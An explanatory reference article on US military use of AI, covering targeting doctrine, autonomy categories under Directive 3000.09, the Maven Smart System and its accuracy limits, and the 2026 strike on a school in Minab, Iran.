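# AI in the US armed forces: decision support, drones and autonomous flight decisions

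## Basic terms of targeting, flight autonomy and human control

The United States armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) both to advise people and to control machines. A program in a headquarters may search satellite images, mark one vehicle as a probable missile launcher and put it at the top of an officer's list. Another program aboard a drone may compare the flight path with a map of the ground and pull the aircraft up before it hits a hill. The headquarters program changes nothing until an officer acts on its recommendation. The terrain program has only a few seconds to act and would be useless if it needed a person's approval. People call both programs military AI, and they often apply arguments about one to the other, even though those arguments don't apply well.

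The Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, by the administration, the Department of War) has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an account by the radio station KJZZ of a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the projects, whose tasks included identifying battlefield targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information or proposes actions, but leaves the decision to a person.

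Autonomy is distinct from AI, and a system can have one without the other. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a defence official who expected some autonomous weapons to keep working without AI. A drone, for example, can act without an operator by following simple fixed rules. A language model that drafts an attack plan uses AI but may have no means of carrying out any part of the plan.

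### A missile launcher in the targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing what to act against and matching a response to it. The most recent public account of how US forces do this is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but had published neither revision when Bloomberg News reported on the later one in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2018 text divides the targeting cycle into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. Suppose a long vehicle under netting at the edge of a wood might be a mobile ballistic missile launcher.

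The first phase ends before anyone looks at the vehicle. In this phase, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, issues guidance that sets the objectives, such as stopping missile attacks on a port. The guidance also sets the priorities, the criteria for identifying a target and who may approve one. Software might help a staff draft the guidance, but the commander issues it.

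Most of the work on the vehicle falls in the second phase, target development. Analysts first study the system around it. In their example of ballistic missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and roads alongside the launchers, because the best way to stop the missiles may be to hit something else. Analysts then open an electronic folder on the vehicle, record what it is and what it does, and choose an aimpoint, the exact spot a weapon should strike. Software is easiest to introduce in this phase. A program can search far more imagery than a staff could, flag shapes that resemble a launcher, add other intelligence to the folder and rank the results. One example is the Maven Smart System, which *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as built for intelligence and targeting.

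People then check the candidate in two ways, vetting and validation. In vetting, which is optional, the commander asks the intelligence agencies to recheck whether the vehicle is a launcher. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if their answer is doubtful. In validation, which applies to every candidate, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A validated launcher goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and embassies are on a separate no-strike list, which staffs must keep up to date. Finally, the commander or a delegate approves a list of targets in order of priority. The order matters because the draft list often has more targets than the force has the weapons and aircraft to strike, and software can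 order such lists quickly.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists work out where the launcher is vulnerable, which weapon would disable it, how many of that weapon they need and what else the blast would damage. Software can do much of the arithmetic. Trained and certified staff normally estimate collateral damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that such calculations are valid only for the conditions on which they are based. For example, a weapon that suits a launcher in an open field may be a poor choice for the same launcher in a village.

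In the fourth phase, the commander decides and assigns forces. A program can propose courses of action (complete options for who strikes what, when and in what order), and the commander picks one and orders it. In the fifth phase, a unit plans and flies the mission. Software may steer the aircraft and guide the missile, while the crew or a remote operator finds the vehicle and releases the weapon. In the sixth phase, assessment, image software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, and people judge whether the launcher is out of action or needs a second attack.

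For targets that appear or move at short notice, such as a mobile launcher, the doctrine provides dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. It follows a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage. The general standard of proof stays the same, but the target folder contains less information. A target is ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, even if analysts would like to know more. Some targets are so urgent that the commander accepts a higher risk in striking them quickly, and only the joint force commander may put a target in that class. Speed is the main attraction of software here. Under the unpublished 2026 doctrine, Bloomberg News found, AI is expected to shorten the time from sensor to shooter. This may also remove time in which a person would have checked the target again.

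### Three kinds of decision in flight

Flight autonomy keeps a drone safe by controlling its route, altitude and distance from the ground and other aircraft. Mission autonomy turns a broad order, such as "patrol this area", into tactics and manoeuvres. Deciding whether to fire a weapon, and at what, is a separate step. CSIS makes a similar division, noting that most drones still need a radio link to an operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. An autonomous mission need not involve a weapon. An article in War on the Rocks lists scouting and delivering supplies as examples alongside strikes.

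An aircraft can be fully autonomous in avoiding the ground and have no autonomy in its use of weapons, because the two tasks require different knowledge. Designers can give the flight computer full command of the controls but no authority to release weapons. To avoid a hill, the computer needs the aircraft's position and speed, a terrain map and a model of how sharply the aircraft can climb. Engineers can work out the right response beforehand and test for it. Before the aircraft fires at a launcher, someone has to judge that the target is a launcher, that the commander wants it hit and that the likely harm to people nearby does not make the attack unlawful. An error in avoiding the ground can spoil a manoeuvre or destroy the drone, while an error in targeting can kill people who had nothing to do with the war.

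Pentagon policy makes the same distinction. The main rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. A surveillance drone that takes off, patrols and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon system. If the Air Force arms it, its category depends on whether a human or the drone selects the targets, not on whether it flies itself.

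Mission autonomy is harder to separate from targeting. A drone that plans its own search pattern in effect determines which vehicles its operator sees, so the operator can make every decision to fire and still be choosing only from vehicles that software has selected.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine does nothing until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene. The terms apply to individual functions rather than a whole aircraft, so a drone's operator can be out of the loop for avoiding hills and in the loop for firing missiles.

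The first two differ in practice when the operator does nothing. The launcher survives if the operator is in the loop, but the weapon destroys it if the operator is on the loop. Supervision from on the loop is therefore limited by the time and information the operator has. The 2026 targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg News quoted it, treats a human in the loop as current practice and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop.

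Official policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than either phrase suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon into a given area for a given hour may have met the standard even if nobody confirms each target.

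### The three weapon categories

US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced the software is. The Department of Defense says a semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may track the target, time the shot and steer itself in. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it dives onto its target and explodes. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, though an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. "Fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous weapons, a category that corresponds to a human in the loop.

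Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. An operator may thus select the launcher by the wood and the two trucks beside it, but a weapon ordered to find and hit any launcher of that model would be autonomous. Just Security raises a case that the definition leaves open, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether each tank still belongs to the group a human selected.

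An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised systems are a subset that also select and engage targets by themselves, but the operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One use the Department of Defense has in mind for them is defending ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. Anduril, a US weapons company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. However, Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target. The drone could work under supervision alone, but it reportedly serves as a semi-autonomous weapon, and both its design and the operating procedures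 keep it in that category.

The usual candidate for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without an operator is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. US policy does not forbid such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any. It uses the label "human out of the loop" only for this type, in contrast to supervised weapons. The directive counts both as autonomous, so a news report about an "autonomous weapon" can mean either.

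### Where decision support falls

Software that picks out a launcher on a headquarters screen fits none of these categories. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems and does not mention decision support. Suppose a program flags the vehicle by the wood, ranks it first and proposes an aircraft and a guided bomb. An officer approves within a minute and the crew attacks. The bomb is at most semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target. The program has no category, although it brought that one vehicle, out of perhaps thousands, to the officer's attention. The Department of Defense lists cueing potential targets to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive covers this function inside a weapon system but not in separate headquarters software.

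A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This assurance could be true even if software had proposed every target in a campaign.

CSIS argues that the definition should include any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read strictly, this wording would still exclude a program whose proposals need an officer's approval, though CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Just Security prefers a lighter revision but finds it unclear how AI agents that draft courses of action would be classified. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the wording may change.

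For now, the safeguard in such a chain is the officer's check. The revised targeting doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to the Russian portal Mail.ru's summary of the Bloomberg report. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. An officer shows this bias by approving the strike because the software ranked the launcher first, even though the newest picture on the same screen shows a milk tanker.

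## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main software US headquarters use to find targets and organise strikes. It gathers intelligence from many sources on one map, marks objects that image-recognition software has detected and suggests which weapon to use against them. An officer can send a strike order from the same screen, but the system remains decision support as long as a person chooses each target and approves each attack. Palantir, which builds most of it, says people do both, according to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

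Officials usually shorten the system's name to Maven, which can be confused with Project Maven, the wider program it came from. Project Maven also produces the image-recognition models, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Maven Smart System displays those models' results alongside the other information a headquarters needs to plan an attack.

### From labelling drone video to directing fire

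During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Satellites added to the backlog. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defence, Robert Work, set up a team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to have software do the first review of the imagery.

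Image-recognition software learns from examples, so people had to label the first ones by hand. By December 2017 they had labelled 150,000 images, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against working on military AI. According to CSIS, Palantir, which sells software for combining data, became the main partner soon afterwards.

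*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a more gradual change. The study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. Cukor wanted software that would connect intelligence with operations, and he found an ally in Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the corps. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised finding, approving and firing at targets, first in simulations and later with live rounds against practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, so each exercise tested their latest changes. At least 21 companies took part. Palantir was at first just one of them, but it became the main supplier of the screens and workflow software, and then a joint lead.

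By then the project was serving artillery units as well as intelligence analysts. This caused friction, partly because the intelligence agencies had planned to spend the money differently.

The Pentagon's intelligence office ran the project at first. In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility for it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, and the new Chief Digital and AI Office. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that part of the move was waiting for Congress to pass a budget. After the split, the NGA produced the image-recognition models, while the AI office paid for Maven's licences and managed its text functions.

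### One vehicle, from sensor to strike order

Suppose a satellite photographs the long vehicle by the wood, a drone films it and a radar scans the area. These sensors may store their data in different formats, and before Maven an analyst might have had to compare printouts from several unconnected systems. Cukor has said that people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, which sounds more like an impression than a measurement. Maven takes in the feeds directly. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024.

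Next, software searches the pictures. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven uses convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels. The network then scores each kind of object engineers trained it to recognise. If the score for "missile launcher" is above a set threshold, the software reports a detection. With a lower threshold, the software detects more launchers but also mistakes more other vehicles, such as timber lorries, for launchers.

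A yellow box now appears around the vehicle on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software attaches coordinates to the detection, so the vehicle also appears on the shared map.

Fusion combines evidence about one object from different sensors. An analyst can look at a radar image of the object's location, or check whether anyone has intercepted radio signals from it. CSIS describes a single map on which users can switch easily between kinds of sensor. Public descriptions are less clear about whether Maven also merges the evidence into one score. If it only shows the sources together, the analyst has to weigh them, whereas a merged score gives the analyst a conclusion that may hide a disagreement between two sources.

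A user has to confirm the label on a detected vehicle before staff can treat it as a candidate target. Accounts differ on whether the user or the system nominates targets. CSIS describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected. Sandboxx, a military news site, writes that the system can nominate targets itself. Both accounts could be right if the software proposes a list and the user picks from it.

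The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes aircraft or other weapons, along with munitions. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. For the vehicle by the wood, the list might show a drone that is close but low on fuel and a jet that is further away. CSIS says Maven also displays information about civilians in the region, but CSIS does not mention civilians among the factors in this comparison. An officer may therefore have to notice the farmhouse behind the wood and reject the top option because of it.

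Finally, Maven sends the request up the chain of command to someone who can approve the strike. After the attack, users can watch the result through the same sensors and store the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems. By September he put the number at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

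A person should therefore act at least twice, once to confirm what the vehicle is and once to approve the strike. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how long people spend on either step or how often they say no, so it is hard to tell whether they check carefully or approve as a matter of routine.

### What the language model does

Maven also includes a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Palantir connects it through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. When CSIS described the system in 2026, the model was Anthropic's Claude, though a dispute with the Pentagon had put its continued use in doubt.

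The model works mainly with text. According to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. One tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build small functions without writing code. A fourth supports the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with its allies.

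An analyst studying the vehicle by the wood could ask whether similar vehicles had stopped there in the past month, instead of reading the reports. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Both of these tasks go beyond looking up information, and a course of action includes a judgment about what to do.

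Separate image-recognition models find the vehicle in the picture, and the language model works from their output. If they have mistaken a milk tanker for a launcher, a summary of recent activity "at the launcher site" will repeat the error in fluent prose, which may make it harder to spot. The language model can suggest a next step but has no authority to approve a strike. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do about them. A 2023 demonstration showed functions that Palantir was still planning, so the company's demonstrations are an uncertain guide to what officers use every day.

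An unnamed NGA official told Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures but cites no test that supports them. The figures could refer to the time it takes to write up a target, the whole process from detection to strike, or something else.

### A thousand an hour, and 20 people instead of 2,000

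Supporters of Maven often cite a figure of 1,000 an hour, but it has referred both to decisions made by people and to recommendations made by software. In 2024 Probasco reported that Army leaders wanted their firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In March 2026 the head of the NGA, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which was relaying a report in The Register. Unlike the Army's goal, Whitworth's figure does not take into account whether the targets are good ones.

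If 20 people did nothing but check recommendations at that rate, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The forces could not strike that many targets anyway. Even the 2026 campaign against Iran averaged about 14 an hour, based on Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days, reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Faster recommendations would do little for such a campaign unless they were also better.

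The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 also comes from Probasco, who writes that a cell of roughly 20 in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one exercise, to study how the Army got the software built. She considered the details of the system inappropriate to publish. She gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate with the comparison, so "performance" could mean any of these.

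Another reason to be careful with the ratio is that the staff of 2003 were fighting a war, while the 18th Airborne Corps achieved its result in exercises. The count of 20 also seems to leave out the company engineers who taught soldiers the system during exercises and noted what frustrated them, and the developers who kept improving the algorithms between exercises. The saving in staff may still be very large, since Maven removes a lot of copying between systems. But nobody has published evidence for a figure as exact as one hundred to one.

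CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. It also writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, because users can check the AI's labels on the screen. But the ability to check the labels does not show that users check them well. To support the claim, the Army would have to compare the mistakes of a cell using Maven with those of a cell working without it.

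### Users, contracts and the memo of March 2026

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official whom Harper quotes. Mazol linked the growth to the war against Iran. Earlier figures are hard to reconcile. In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. Tom's Hardware gives a later figure of more than 20,000, four times the number in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 at that time. Perhaps one count included everyone with an account and the other only active users.

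The Marine Corps reported that some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training event in August 2026. Until that autumn only certain Marine commands had access, and only through one secret network. A licence that began on 1 October opened Maven to the whole service, including the reserves.

Many of these users have no role in choosing targets. Marines now file their situation reports in Maven, for example. Stanley has also named logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The number of users therefore shows how far the software has spread, but is a poor measure of how many people use it to plan attacks.

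Terrill writes that the government owns the platform, though Palantir develops it. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and in May 2025 it raised the limit to $1.3 billion. (A Tom's Hardware headline gives $13 billion, but the article itself gives $1.3 billion.) Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that the Pentagon has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to widen access to Maven. The August 2026 memo in that title provides up to $243.9 million for other or unspecified Palantir services. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, justified it by pointing to delays in making munitions, so it may have little to do with Maven.

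Feinberg had already ordered officials on 9 March 2026 to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formal purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, which makes long-term funding easier to obtain. He also told the NGA to hand oversight of Maven to the AI office within 30 days, and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir.

Oversight of Maven seems to have moved to the AI office, since CSIS later described the move as recent. It is less certain whether Maven has become a program of record. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described that status as something Feinberg had directed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced it since. The AI office appears to have become the Super Intelligence Office. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger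 after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts wanted the renamed office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had supplied.

Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". He said no human hands would be involved in the template or its dissemination, so he probably meant standard reports that software fills in and sends. There seems to be no public confirmation that this has begun. Officers would still decide whether to strike, but an officer might be the first person to read the report. Previously, an analyst would have had a chance to notice signs that a vehicle was civilian, such as a dairy's name on its side.

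### How accurate is the image recognition?

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are too old to show how well it performs today. Press reports from 2024 described tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came largely from deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it cites no new test of object recognition.

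Project Maven hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, so the Pentagon probably has newer results, but it does not appear to have published them. Tom's Hardware reports a 25% rate of "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting, which it attributes to CSIS research. It does not explain which system this describes or what counted as an error, so the figure is weak evidence about Maven.

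Some soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is good evidence that experienced users can catch a failing detector. But these soldiers had engineers beside them and learned the system's weaknesses in regular exercises. A new user may not recognize when the system is performing poorly.

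The 60% figure seems to describe how often the software gives a real object the right label. Even an updated figure would not show how often a yellow box is right, which an officer looking at one needs to know. That also depends on how many false alarms the software raises and how rare the targets are.

### One hundred launchers among 10,000 objects

Imagine that Maven's sensors cover 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. (These rates are invented for the example.) It flags 90 launchers and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, which makes 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

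90 / (90 + 495) = 0.154, or about 15%.

The detector catches nine launchers in ten, but there are 99 other objects for every launcher, so even a small error rate among those objects produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The detector is still useful for searching. At one minute per object, an analyst would need about 167 hours to look at everything, but less than ten hours to look at the 585 alarms. The alarms would make a terrible target list, with more than five wrong objects for every launcher. To make the list 90% right without losing any of the 90 launchers, fusion and human checks would have to reject 98% of the 495 false alarms, leaving 10. To make it 99% right, they could let through no more than one.

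Suppose a second source, such as radar, has the same error rates as the detector and errs independently of it. It confirms 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the false alarms. An analyst then reviews the confirmed objects, accepting 95% of the launchers and rejecting 80% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Launchers on the list | Other objects on the list | Share that are launchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
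| All objects | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After image recognition | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After an independent second source | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| After the analyst's check | 77 | 5 | 94% |

The final list is much better, but it still contains five objects that are not launchers, and the process has lost 23 real ones. A stricter analyst could remove some of the five but might also remove more real launchers.

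Most of the improvement comes from the second source, and depends on its mistakes being independent of the first source's, which they often won't be. A timber lorry carrying a long pipe may look like a launcher to both a camera and a radar, and an enemy can build decoys to fool both. If the second source confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 248 would remain and only a quarter of the list would be real launchers. The same analyst would then pass 77 launchers and about 50 other objects. Two feeds from similar cameras, read by the same recognition model, could be worse still, because they might make nearly all the same mistakes.

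The analyst's check must also be independent. An analyst who accepts whatever the camera and the radar agree on adds nothing, and all 25 false alarms in the original example would go forward. To catch false alarms, the analyst needs time and evidence the software has not used, such as tyre tracks, a report from someone nearby or the fact that the vehicle makes the same trip every morning.

The list also becomes less accurate as a campaign succeeds. If the force destroys 90 of the 100 launchers and the other objects stay where they are, the same detector will find nine of the ten remaining launchers and raise the same 495 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be right. An officer who learned in the first week how far to trust the yellow boxes would have to trust them much less by the end of the campaign.

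## The 2026 air campaign against Iran and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US headquarters used the Maven Smart System to help run their part of the air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, and Pentagon officials cite the campaign as proof of what AI can do in war. On the first day, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry have blamed the strike partly on too much trust in Maven, though old intelligence about the building seems to have mattered more.

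### What officials credit to AI

Cameron Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. "That's using AI at scale," he told the conference where Harper heard him. The total is good evidence of how much US forces attacked but weak evidence of how much AI contributed, because "helped" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map. In the remarks Harper reports, Stanley did not say how many of the targets the software had found or ranked, or how many turned out to be what the planners thought they were. He also did not compare the campaign with one fought without Maven.

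Reporters have learned more, mostly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg News spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike and to more than two dozen other people for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which appears in the Los Angeles Times. According to the article, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

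This is the most specific public claim about what Maven changed in the war, and the Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed it. Maven shortened work that included assessing how each target fitted the operation's aims. That assessment overlaps with validation, the formal check of each target, so Maven may have saved time on checking as well as on copying and sorting.

Anthropic's AI tools were also used in the Iran operations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report does not describe the tasks.

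### How long people had to check each target

The campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 342 a day. The first day's 1,000 targets were roughly three times that rate, or one every 86 seconds. If ten people had been on duty around the clock that day and had done nothing but review targets, they would have had 14,400 person-minutes in total, or 14.4 for each target.

| Pace | Targets a day | One target every | Person-minutes per target, ten on duty | Person-minutes per target, fifty on duty |
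|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14.4 | 72 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 min 13 s | 42 | 210 |

The figure of ten reviewers is only illustrative, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets. Keeping ten on duty all day would take 30 people working eight-hour shifts, and US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, may have had many more. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander's delegate each reviewed a target in turn, they would have to share the 14.4 minutes and would have less than five each.

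A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes all the checking happened on the day of the strike. Many of the first day's targets were probably bases and other fixed sites that analysts had studied for months or years. If 900 of the 1,000 had already passed a full check and needed only two minutes each to confirm that nothing had changed, they would take up 1,800 of the 14,400 minutes and leave 126 minutes for each of the other 100. So the pace of the strikes alone can't show that reviewers were rushed. The slower weeks that followed may even have been harder on them, if planners had used up the prepared targets and were adding new ones.

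A different risk with targets prepared in advance is that the file is out of date. A two-minute check won't reveal this unless the reviewer checks another source. Planners had put the Minab school on the target list before the war began, so nobody had to judge it in 86 seconds. The time pressure came earlier, in the last days of February. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for settling the list.

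### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had once been part of a compound belonging to the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base and each had its own entrance, according to commercial satellite images described in the Los Angeles Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Stewart and Ali used archived copies of the school's website to establish that the school was next to the base.

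The school had 403 pupils and was in session when the missiles hit. The Los Angeles Times reports two Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles that fly to a programmed location, while an Iranian newspaper reports at least three missiles. The journalist Jeremy Scahill recounts in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that a preschool teacher described an explosion that broke her classroom windows, quickly followed by another that brought down concrete. When she led her pupils outside, the main building was on fire.

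Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound next door. This makes a stray missile unlikely. It seems more likely that planners had a list of the base's buildings and the school was on it.

Counts of the dead have moved closer together over time. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths in all, which the Minab prosecutor later reduced to 156, according to the Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. The 156 included 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and most of the others were parents. Drop Site News, for which Scahill reported, also counted at least 156 dead after its reporters spoke to parents, teachers and rescuers. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives an independent count of 157, including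 123 children. The United States has published no figure.

Some people doubted the early reports. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Banafsheh Zand pointed out that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any death toll. She also asked why boys would have been at a girls' school. The school appears to have taught both. The 120 pupils killed were 73 boys and 47 girls, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. A death toll of 156 or 157 now seems more reliable than the earlier 168.

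### Nine months of investigation

President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. By 6 March, US military investigators thought it likely that their own forces were responsible, two officials told Stewart and Ali. Other sources told them that the United States and Israel had divided Iran between them, with US forces attacking naval targets in the south. The weapon also suggests that US forces were responsible, because the United States was the only country in the war known to fire Tomahawks.

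On 13 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. According to Shalev, the head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the House of Representatives in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. No senior official appears to have gone further in public. In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

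Reports on the state of the inquiry conflict. CNN found in July that the Pentagon had for months failed to start the final phase, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. There may have been two inquiries. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays CNN, mentions a delayed intelligence review and a separate investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike.

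In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, and the 30 days would not start as long as it says so. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that Washington had neither accepted responsibility nor published its findings.

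The most authoritative public findings therefore come from the United Nations. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, reported on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The panel concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that there was no evidence of military use. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day as the school strike. Centcom denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

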